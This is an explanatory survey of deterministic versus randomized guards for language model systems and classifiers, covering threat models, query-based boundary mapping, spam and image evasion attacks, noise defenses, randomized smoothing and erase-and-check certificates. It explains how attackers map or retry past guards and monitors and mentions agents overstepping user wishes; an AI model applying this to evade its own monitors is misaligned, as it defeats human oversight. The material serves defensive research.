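# Deterministic and Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Systems

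## What it means for a defense to be deterministic or random

Deterministic and randomized defenses are two ways to protect a language model system from people who try to misuse it. Such a system consists of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the software around it, which passes text to the model, handles its replies and, in many products, carries out actions the model proposes. Most systems also contain guards, which are components that decide whether a request, an answer or an action may go through. A deterministic defense always returns the same verdict for the same input. This makes it easy to test and to check afterwards, but attackers can test it too. A randomized defense decides partly by chance, so its verdict on the same input can change. This makes it harder for both attackers and defenders to study, and a blocked request may get through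 on another try.

### Where guards sit

The simplest guards check text. An input filter examines the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter examines the reply before it reaches the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards, also describes a kind that operates between these two points and reads the numbers the model computes internally while it generates an answer. In the survey's formal description, a guard takes one piece of content and returns either "allow" or "block", and after a block the system sends a stock refusal instead of the reply. An attack therefore succeeds only if the guard returns "allow" and the model still produces something harmful.

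Some guards are short programs of hand-written rules. The one in *Enmo Safety* (2026) uses regular expressions (text search patterns) to look for signs of harmful intent or attempts to bypass the model's safety training. The matches add up to a risk score from 0 to 4. If the score reaches a set threshold and the model has answered with instructions, code or quantities, the program replaces them with a refusal.

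Other guards are trained classifiers, programs that have learned from examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate stage that uses more. The classifiers assess each reply together with the request, since a reply in coded language can look harmless on its own. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges.

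An agent is a language model that acts, such as by running commands, editing files, sending mail or buying things, and its guard judges the actions it proposes. A guard that watches a system's traffic or actions and flags some for blocking or review is called a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the monitor in the company's coding agent combines rules and learning. Harmless actions on a fixed list, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Riskier actions go to a second language model that classifies them. It first gives a one-word verdict, and it reasons at length and decides again only if that verdict is to block.

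### Four designs and one example

A deterministic guard is a function *f*(*x*) of the input *x* whose value is either "allow" or "block". A randomized guard is a function *f*(*x*, *r*), where *r* is a random draw, so *x* alone does not determine the result. The decision boundary separates the inputs a guard allows from those it blocks.

A filter might give each request a risk score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1 and block it if the score is 0.5 or more. Two requests that differ by a single word can fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The filter can be randomized by changing the threshold to 0.5 + *r*, where *r* is drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. Requests that score below 0.4 then always pass, and those that score 0.6 or above are always blocked. For scores in between, the probability of passing is (0.6 − *s*(*x*)) / 0.2, which is 10 per cent for a request that scores 0.58.

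Discussions of "random" defenses often conflate designs that differ in how and when the program chooses *r*. A fixed guard has no *r*, or draws it once and keeps it permanently. A guard with fresh randomness draws a new *r* for every request. A guard that changes only occasionally might draw *r* on Monday and keep it all week, behaving exactly like a fixed guard between changes. A keyed guard computes *r* from the text of the request and a secret key. Its thresholds look random to anyone without the key, but it is deterministic by the definition above because the same text always gets the same *r*.

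The table's example is a harmful request that scores 0.58. One attacker sends it ten times unchanged, and another sends ten different wordings of it that all score 0.58.

| Guard | Threshold | Same text ten times | Ten different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always 0.5 | No try passes | No try passes |
| Fresh randomness | New for every request | 65% chance that at least one passes | 65% chance that at least one passes |
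| Weekly change | New every Monday | All pass in one week out of ten, none in the others | All pass in one week out of ten, none in the others |
| Keyed | Computed from text and key | 10% chance that all pass, otherwise none | 65% chance that at least one passes |

An attack that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The keyed guard stops an attacker who repeats the same request, but an attacker who rewords it gets a new draw each time.

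The fixed guard does best on this request, but it loses that advantage if the attacker finds a wording that scores 0.49. It then allows the request every time, while the guard with fresh randomness still blocks it on 45 per cent of tries. Randomness also affects honest users. A harmless question that scores 0.42 always passes the fixed guard, but the guard with fresh randomness blocks it one time in ten.

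A defense can also fall between deterministic and fully random. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) built one for an image classifier by rotating through a list of between 1 and 100 seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its pseudo-random draws, and the same seed always produces the same draws. With one seed the defense is deterministic, and with three an attacker encounters every variation of it by submitting the same image three times in a row.

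### The other meaning of "deterministic"

Security engineers often use "deterministic" differently. Microsoft (2025) calls a defense deterministic if its design guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes an attack less likely to work. The company counts Prompt Shields, its trained classifier for malicious instructions hidden in documents and other inputs, as probabilistic. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) make the same distinction in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. Their example of a deterministic control is a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They call guards that rely on trained models non-deterministic and warn that new attacks can still get past them.

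That usage describes whether a guard holds against every attack of a certain kind, whereas arguments about randomness concern whether it gives the same answer to the same input twice. In the second sense, a trained classifier can be deterministic. With fixed weights and a fixed threshold, it gives the same text the same score and verdict each time, even when the verdict is wrong, leaving aside small unintended variations in how computers run such models. Conversely, a hard-coded rule can be random. For example, a shop could send one purchase in twenty, chosen at random, to a human reviewer.

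An error rate alone doesn't show whether a defense is deterministic or random. When Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the monitor missed 17 per cent. The sample is small, and the figure is consistent with two different kinds of monitor. In one, about a sixth of such actions always pass and the rest never do, so repeating a blocked action is useless. In the other, every action has a 17 per cent chance of passing on each try, so the probability that at least one of ten independent tries passes is about 84 per cent. Only testing the monitor on the same action several times would distinguish the two.

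### What the attacker can see, try and lose

Whether randomness helps the defender depends on the attacker. Researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Attackers differ in how much of a system they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and code, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and observe what the system returns. Black-box attacks are called score-based if they use numerical scores returned by the system, and decision-based if they use only its final output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users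 have. Some monitors let an action run and silently flag it for later review, so the attacker doesn't see even a verdict.

The number of queries also matters, because a guard that holds for a hundred queries may not hold for a hundred thousand. Red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to attack its own system, sent 695,000 queries to an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, roughly one for every 53,000 queries, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *SoK*, a separate survey of attacks and defenses by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), treats the query budget as part of any security claim.

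Systems also differ in what happens after an attack fails. Lucas and colleagues assume that querying is cheap and carries no risk, which seems true of an anonymous user with a script and many accounts, but is not true of every system. In Claude Code, automatic approval ends after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and a human has to approve actions from then on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attacker who has taken over the agent through text planted in a web page therefore cannot simply keep trying.

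Finally, attackers differ in how many successes they need. A thief may need only one leaked password, while the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers were looking for one method that would draw detailed answers to eight different dangerous questions. Suppose a random guard lets each question through one time in ten. If the attacker can retry without penalty, getting all eight through takes about 80 tries on average. If the first block ends the attempt, the chance of getting all eight through is one in a hundred million. A pass rate therefore means little unless the defender also states what happens after a blocked try.

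### What may stay secret

The usual standard for testing a defense is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works, apart from secret keys and random draws, and designs the attack around it. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses for language models against such attackers and found attack success rates above 90 per cent for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Carlini and colleagues argue that testing against an attacker who does not adapt is of very limited use.

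This follows a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The details of a guard are often public in practice. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) examines a guard that follows a recipe its vendor has published, so an attacker can look up the questions it uses to assess each message and the probabilities at which it sends a message to review (0.35) or takes stronger action (0.70).

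The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random draws meet both conditions, provided the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. If the defense adds the same random vector to every output, that vector fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

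A hidden but permanent threshold for the filter above does not meet these conditions. It could be replaced quickly, but every verdict narrows the range in which it could lie. A threshold that changes weekly leaks in the same way, but what an attacker has learned goes out of date at each change. A good key is replaceable and very hard to work out from verdicts. A classifier's weights are a poor secret because replacing them may require retraining the classifier.

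### The two positions

Researchers proposed randomized defenses before language models had guards. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) considers a spammer who guesses which features a filter relies on and removes them from the message. It proposes randomizing the classifier both in training and in use, so that those features are harder to guess. In tests on spam and network intrusions, this made a random forest harder to evade, even though a random forest already combines many partly random decision trees.

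Lucas and colleagues disagree and advise avoiding randomness where possible. They consider an attacker who needs only one success, faces no penalty for failures and resends the same input until it gets through. They compared three randomized image defenses with deterministic versions and concluded that most of the protection came from other parts of the design. They accept that randomness makes black-box query attacks harder, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. It is partly about how much an attacker learns from each verdict of a fixed guard, and whether noise hinders the attacker's search more than unpenalized retries help it. It is also about whether the noise itself protects anything or only hides weaknesses from the people testing the guard, and whether they can trust a guard whose verdicts they cannot reproduce. If an operator can make repeated queries difficult enough,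 the choice between the two kinds of guard may matter much less than either side supposes.

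## The case for randomness: a fixed boundary can be mapped by repeated queries

Whatever an attacker learns about a fixed guard stays true, which supporters of randomized guards regard as the central weakness of deterministic ones. The attacker can combine the verdicts from repeated queries to work out where the decision boundary lies.

Suppose a filter blocks every request whose risk score reaches a secret threshold between 0 and 1, and an attacker can write a request with any score. The attacker first sends one that scores 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the threshold is 0.5 or lower, and if the filter allows it, the threshold is higher. Either result rules out half of the range. The attacker then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining range, and after *n* queries the threshold lies in an interval of width 1/2ⁿ. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth, and 20 narrow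 it to less than a millionth. An attacker who tried the possible values in order might need a million queries for the same precision.

This method, called binary search, never returns to a half it has discarded, so one wrong answer can confine the rest of the search to the wrong half. If the filter draws a new threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for every request, as in the earlier example, the search ends at an arbitrary point in that range, a second search ends at a different point, and most of the 20 queries are wasted.

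In this simple case the attacker loses little, because any request that scores below 0.4 still passes every time. Randomness helps most against attackers who need to detect small differences in score, because the noise hides those but not large ones. Many attackers do need to, because they can't set a score directly. They must work out which of thousands of words or pixels to change, and each change may shift the score only slightly.

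### Learning a spam filter from its verdicts

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) extended binary search to filters with many features. The attacker is a spammer whose ideal message the filter blocks, and every change makes the message less useful to the spammer. The spammer sends test messages and observes which ones the filter blocks, looking for the most useful version that gets through.

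The filter is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker changes the blocked message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature locates the boundary and lets the attacker place a message at a known distance from it. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight, so these distances reveal the relative weights of all the features. The attacker can then get past the filter with the least effort by changing only the feature with the most weight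 per unit of effort. Each further query halves the error, so extra precision takes few queries.

Words are harder to probe than numbers, since a word is either in the message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker can manage without this information. They start from an allowed message that differs from the ideal one in many words, then undo changes, or replace two changes with one, as long as the filter still allows the result. If every change counts equally, this procedure ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

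Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, the attacker typically needed about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it needed 261,000 and 119,000. In more than half of the runs, the attacker changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered, which made up 16 per cent of runs for one filter and 28 per cent for the other. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker who knew the subject would need far fewer queries. They ended by asking how well the method would work against a noisy classifier, or one that its owner often retrains.

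*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result beyond linear filters, showing that an attacker can find an input that evades detection with little modification, without mapping the whole boundary. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, then proved more generally that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can copy it efficiently. The attacker collects inputs and the classifier's verdicts on them, then trains on this data with the defender's learning method. Because that method produced the original classifier, the attacker can make the copy as accurate as they like.

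This argument fails if the defender chooses between classifiers at random. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and for each input the defender uses one with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Vorobeychik and Li showed that the attacker's best copy is then wrong on a fraction Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of inputs, however much data the attacker collects. If the classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs and the defender chooses each with equal probability, the best copy is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs.

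The formula also limits what the defender can gain. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so choosing between them at random hides little, while adding a poor classifier hides more but lets more spam through. When Vorobeychik and Li trained pairs of filters on email from the company Enron, randomizing clearly made the filters harder for the attacker to copy when the training sets were small, but this advantage faded with more training data as the two filters became alike. Their analysis favoured choosing between the classifiers with equal probability against targeted attacks, whereas always using the better classifier was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

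### Faster searches on image classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers have since made such searches much more efficient. A classifier receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers. The attacker looks for a change to those numbers that is too small for people to notice but makes the classifier mislabel the object.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the classifier returns. It starts from an image that gets a wrong label, such as random static, and takes small random steps towards the original image. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong, and so moves along the boundary to a point very close to the original. The changes it found were about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries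 per image on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although far fewer were enough to find a change that people could hardly see.

Many of those queries went to failed steps, which the Boundary Attack discards. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that learns from failures as well as successes. It first runs a binary search between a wrongly labelled image and the original to find a point on the boundary. It then sends a batch of slightly altered copies of the boundary image, about 100 at first, each shifted in a random direction, and records which side of the boundary each one falls on. By adding up the directions that crossed and subtracting those that did not, it estimates the most direct way across the boundary. It takes a step that way, searches for the boundary again and repeats. On ImageNet pictures, this attack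 came closer to the original after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did after 20,000.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an even simpler attack on classifiers that reveal their scores. The attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the next one shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On ImageNet, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its type.

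### How noise spoils a comparison

Score-based attacks get a number from each query. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct label's lead on image *x*, so that the attack succeeds once *f* falls below zero. An attacker can take a small step of size *μ* in a random direction *u* and calculate

[*f*(*x* + *μu*) − *f*(*x*)] / *μ*,

which estimates how steeply the lead rises or falls in that direction. This works anywhere, even far from the boundary. Decision-based attacks get only a label, which carries far less information. Far from the boundary, every slightly altered copy gets the same label and the attacker learns nothing about direction. Such an attack has to find the boundary first and then stay close to it.

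In both cases, the attacker learns by comparing answers to nearly identical inputs. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that these attacks assume each answer is for the exact input the attacker sent. Their defense breaks that assumption by adding a little new random noise to every pixel for each query before the image reaches the classifier. It takes one line of code and no retraining.

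In their example, the input is a single number, and an attacker wants to compare the classifier's output at 1.000 and 1.001. The defender's random noise happens to be +0.08 for the first query and −0.03 for the second, so the classifier evaluates 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker believes the input increased by 0.001, but it actually decreased by 0.109.

The same problem affects a search that only checks whether a change helped. Byun and colleagues measured how much noise of this kind moved the lead on small test images and found a standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose a change truly lowers the lead by 0.01, and the measurements before and after it each carry independent, normally distributed noise with that standard deviation. The comparison would then be wrong about 43 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. An attack like Square Attack would keep many changes that raise the lead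 and discard many that lower it.

In decision-based attacks, the noise pushes images back and forth across the boundary. In tests by Byun and colleagues, three decision-based attacks succeeded on an average of 8 per cent of ImageNet images with noise, compared with 12 per cent for three score-based attacks. These results do not support Brendel and colleagues' expectation that decision-based attacks would withstand randomness better than score-based ones.

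Ordinary users notice little of this noise because their images mostly lie far from the boundary, while a decision-based attack has to work right next to it. In tests on small images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Byun and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed the label of 2.1 per cent of ordinary images but about 25 per cent of those sent by attackers. The defender can add the same noise to every image without identifying the attacker, because it mostly affects the attacker's images.

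A defender can also add noise to the output. If the noise changes only the reported scores and never the label, ordinary users keep their accuracy, but the system gains no protection against an attacker who looks only at labels. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Dashed Line Defense*, whose method changes only the scores.

### How much protection noise gives

Byun and colleagues report the most favourable results. They ran six attacks on ImageNet pictures with up to 20,000 queries each. Adding noise of 0.01 cut the attacks' average success rate from 87.9 to 10.0 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 76.13 to 75.47 per cent. Even noise a tenth as strong cut the success rate to 29.5 per cent. However, the attackers ran their usual programs without adjusting for the noise.

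Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied nearly the same defense and asked what determines its strength. With noise of size *ν*, the attacker who wants to compare *f*(*x* + *μu*) with *f*(*x*) gets

*f*(*x* + *μu* + *νv*₁) − *f*(*x* + *νv*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are separate random draws. Qin and colleagues found that what matters is the ratio *ν*/*μ*, the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's step. If the noise is much smaller than the step, the attacker barely notices it. If it is much larger, the noise drowns out the difference the attacker is trying to measure.

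An attacker who knows this can take larger steps. In one test by Qin and colleagues, with noise and steps both at 0.01, an attack that estimates slopes almost never failed. But larger steps make the slope estimates less accurate. When they raised the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rates of two such attacks rose from about 5 per cent to between 23 and 26 per cent. The defender therefore wants noise large enough to push attackers into steps too coarse to be useful, but small enough to keep the classifier accurate.

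Their theory supports this picture but does not prove that the defense works. It gives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, and that limit grows roughly with the square of *ν*/*μ* when the ratio is large. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower limit. With only an upper limit of a million queries, for example, an attack might still succeed after a hundred.

Qin and colleagues report more mixed results than Byun and colleagues, partly because they let the attackers choose the best step size and average several answers to the same query. On ImageNet, noise of 0.02 lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent. It raised the failure rate of Bandit, a slope-estimating attack, from 2 to 54 per cent of pictures. NES, another slope-estimating attack, went from never failing to failing on about a quarter, and its successful runs took three times as many queries.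 The noise had little effect on Square Attack, which still succeeded on 90 per cent of pictures and needed only about 80 queries on average when it did.

Noise worked better in combination with other defenses. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist attacks by training it on attacked images. With this training alone, Square Attack failed on 16 per cent of pictures, and adding noise of 0.05 raised that to 39 per cent. Adversarial training caused most of the loss in ordinary accuracy, lowering it to 62 per cent, and the noise lowered it further to 58 per cent.

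Fu and colleagues report more recent figures for the random noise defense. They ran the standard version of Square Attack, with at most 2,500 queries per picture, on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, noise 0.01 | Attacked, noise 0.02 | Not attacked, noise 0.01 | Not attacked, noise 0.02 |
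|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 1.6 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 97.7 | 95.7 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

Fu and colleagues used only pictures that the classifiers labelled correctly without noise, so accuracy with neither noise nor attack is 100 per cent. The noise lowers WideResNet's accuracy by 2.6 or 4.2 points when there is no attack. This probably overstates the loss in everyday use, since noise can also correct wrong labels, and the test excluded pictures that were mislabelled without it. Doubling the noise raised accuracy under attack modestly, by 6.9 points for WideResNet and less for the other two classifiers.

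These are large effects for a measure that takes so little computation, and they are the best evidence that supporters of randomness have. They also depend heavily on the attacker. The same type of noise left Square Attack with a success rate of 90 per cent in one study and stopped about half of its attempts in another, where the attacker had a quarter as many queries and did not adjust to the noise. Researchers are still looking for stronger defenses of this type, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shows.

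Noise doesn't have this effect on attackers who don't need the comparisons. Some build their own classifier, find an image that fools it and hope that the image fools the target too. Byun and colleagues did not expect noise to stop this, and they found noise alone ineffective against an attack that combines queries with hints from the attacker's own models. An attacker who has a guard's weights, or a good copy of the guard, can likewise do most of the searching in private.

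### What carries over to text

All these measurements of noise come from image classifiers. One difference with a language model guard is that the attacker usually sees only whether the guard blocked the request, not a score, so the relevant attacks are decision-based. This rules out the least disruptive form of randomness, which adds noise to the reported scores without changing the verdicts. A guard that shows only verdicts can confuse an attacker only by changing some of them, and some of those verdicts will be on honest users' requests.

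That loss of accuracy could be a serious obstacle. Random changes to 2 per cent of verdicts may be tolerable in an image classifier that is already wrong a quarter of the time. But Anthropic's newer classifiers flag only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and random errors on about 2 per cent of exchanges would far exceed that figure. The actual error rate might be much lower, since most everyday requests are probably far from the boundary, but the image results can't show whether it would be.

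Binary search also works on text. Suppose a spam filter blocks one message and allows another that differs from it in 1,000 words. An attacker can swap half of the differing words and check the verdict to learn which half contains a change that flips it. Repeating this narrows the search to a single word in about ten queries. Like the search for a threshold, this relies on consistent answers, so a random guard would disrupt it in the same way.

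Slopes are harder to estimate for text because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. In their 2018 paper on randomized spam filters, Yang and Chen caution that methods designed for images may not suit features such as the words in an email. The defender also can't add a little noise to a word, as one can to a pixel, so the randomness has to enter elsewhere, such as in the threshold or the choice of classifiers. Yang and Chen randomized the choice of classifiers, partly because ordinary filters rely heavily on a few signs of spam. In a random forest of 100 decision trees trained on spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. An attacker who finds those features has most of what they need, unless the filter varies which trees it uses.

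Attackers on text also have more freedom than attackers on images, who need precise knowledge of the boundary because their changes must be too small to notice. A text attacker can completely reword a harmful request as long as the answer is still useful. If one rewording lowers the risk score from 0.8 to 0.3, randomly varying the threshold by 0.1 does not hide the improvement. Noise should therefore help most against automated searches that make progress through many small edits, and least against a person who tries a few very different approaches.

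Probing of this kind is common. Yang and Chen cite research that found many malware authors uploading their programs to public scanning sites and altering them until the scanners raised no alarm. One clean result is enough with a fixed scanner, because the same program will pass the same scanner anywhere, but a program that passes a random scanner may have passed by chance. If a request has one chance in ten of passing, an attacker who sees it pass once and relies on it will usually fail the next time. Attackers therefore have to test each version repeatedly to know which one is safe to use.

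## The case for randomized smoothing: noise that yields a guarantee

In randomized smoothing, the guard makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the majority verdict. For some inputs, the defender can then prove that no alteration up to a stated size will change the verdict, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. This differs from using noise to hide a decision boundary, which is little use against an attacker who has the guard's weights and can search in private.

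### Perturb, classify, vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the method for images. They train an ordinary classifier on noisy images so that it can handle noise later. To classify a new image, the program makes *n* copies and adds separate random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The classifier labels every copy, and the program counts the labels.

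The program returns the leading label if it is far ahead, and abstains if the top two are so close that their order could be due to chance. On ImageNet photographs, with a 0.1 per cent limit on the chance of returning the wrong label, the program abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the program to abstain by altering an image until the vote is nearly even. A guard must treat an abstention as either "allow" or "block". Blocking is safer, but it also stops honest users whose requests happen to split the vote.

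### The certified radius

Let *p*_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label, and *p*_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label stays the same for every alteration smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here *R* is the certified radius. It measures the size of an alteration as a straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

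Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 99 per cent of noisy copies "cat" and 1 per cent "dog". Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An alteration of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 256 brightness levels.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image, and 99 per cent of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels "cat". An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the cloud. The "cat" region could have any shape, so the proof assumes the shape that would lose the most copies when the cloud moves. That shape has a flat edge at right angles to the attacker's movement. For 99 per cent of the cloud to lie inside, the edge must be 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16. The attacker has to move the centre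 that far before half of the copies fall outside. After a move of 0.5, at least 91 per cent are still labelled "cat", and after a move of 1.0, at least 63 per cent are.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to neural networks too large for anyone to analyse directly. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the formula can't be improved without more information, because for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same *p*_A and *p*_B would change its majority label.

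More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' best results on ImageNet.

| Certified radius | Correct with no attack | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The undefended ImageNet classifier in Byun and colleagues' experiments classified about 76 per cent of images correctly, so certifying even the smallest of these radii noticeably reduces accuracy.

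### A proof that rests on samples

Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large neural network, so the program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. They then put this limit into the formula. The theorem itself is certain, but an unlucky set of copies can make the limit too high, so each certificate has a chance of at most 0.1 per cent of giving too large a radius.

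Estimating *p*_A from samples also limits the radius. If all 100 copies get the same label, this shows only that *p*_A is at least about 0.933, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

The certificate also depends on the attacker not knowing the noise in advance. Suppose a guard always uses the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knows them. The theorem still guarantees that most possible noise patterns would give the right label, but the attacker only needs an alteration that gives the wrong label with 51 of these 100, and can search for one as with any other deterministic classifier. The certificate then no longer holds, although Lucas and colleagues' comparisons suggest that much of the practical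 protection may remain.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model and the original input but chooses the alteration before the program draws the noise. The program draws new noise for every query, so it doesn't have to keep a seed secret permanently.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation required, which they estimate at about 2,000 runs of the model per input. Their method uses 50 runs to choose a label, then a single run to decide whether to approve the prediction. In an ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, it certified 56 per cent of images, compared with 70 per cent for the full method. The new method also gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only how often, on average over all inputs, the program approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. If that limit were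 5 per cent and 1 per cent of a guard's traffic were harmful, the guard could wrongly approve every harmful request and still stay within the limit.

### Counting edits instead of distances

A certificate for text usually covers attacks up to a certain number of edits. An edit can change, insert or delete a character or a token (a word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit). *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing doesn't need normally distributed noise or continuous data. For text, smoothing can leave out words at random.

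*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a randomized smoothing method that uses multiple copies of the input. Each copy keeps a random selection of the tokens that carry meaning, and a classifier labels each copy. If an attacker changes one token, the change can affect only the copies that include that token.

Suppose a request has 50 such tokens and each copy keeps 10. One changed token appears in 20 per cent of copies, at least one of two appears in 36 per cent, and at least one of three in just under 50 per cent. If 95 per cent of copies led to the verdict "harmful" before the attack, at least 59 per cent still do after two changes, which is a majority. After three changes, the share could fall to 45 per cent, so the certified radius is two tokens. If each copy kept all 50 tokens, a single change would affect every copy and this method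 would give no certificate. Keeping fewer tokens allows a larger radius but makes each copy harder to judge.

A radius of two tokens is small, because people trying to misuse a chatbot don't need to hide their changes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the added text can even be longer than the harmful request.

Their own method, erase-and-check, gives a certificate without any noise. It assumes that the attacker appends up to *d* tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The guard runs the filter on the whole message, then removes up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the message if the filter flags any version. One version must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the guard blocks the message whatever the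 attacker added.

The proof is a few lines long and holds with certainty if the filter is deterministic. The guard's certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate at 92 per cent with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with a small trained classifier, although the test requests came from the same collection as the classifier's training examples. With additions of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97 per cent of safe requests.

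Erase-and-check needs many more checks when the attacker has more freedom over where to add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens only at the end, it needs 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of that length anywhere in a 100-token message, it needs about 2,000. If the added tokens can be scattered through the message, it needs about 167,000 checks for three tokens and more than 10²⁰ for 20.

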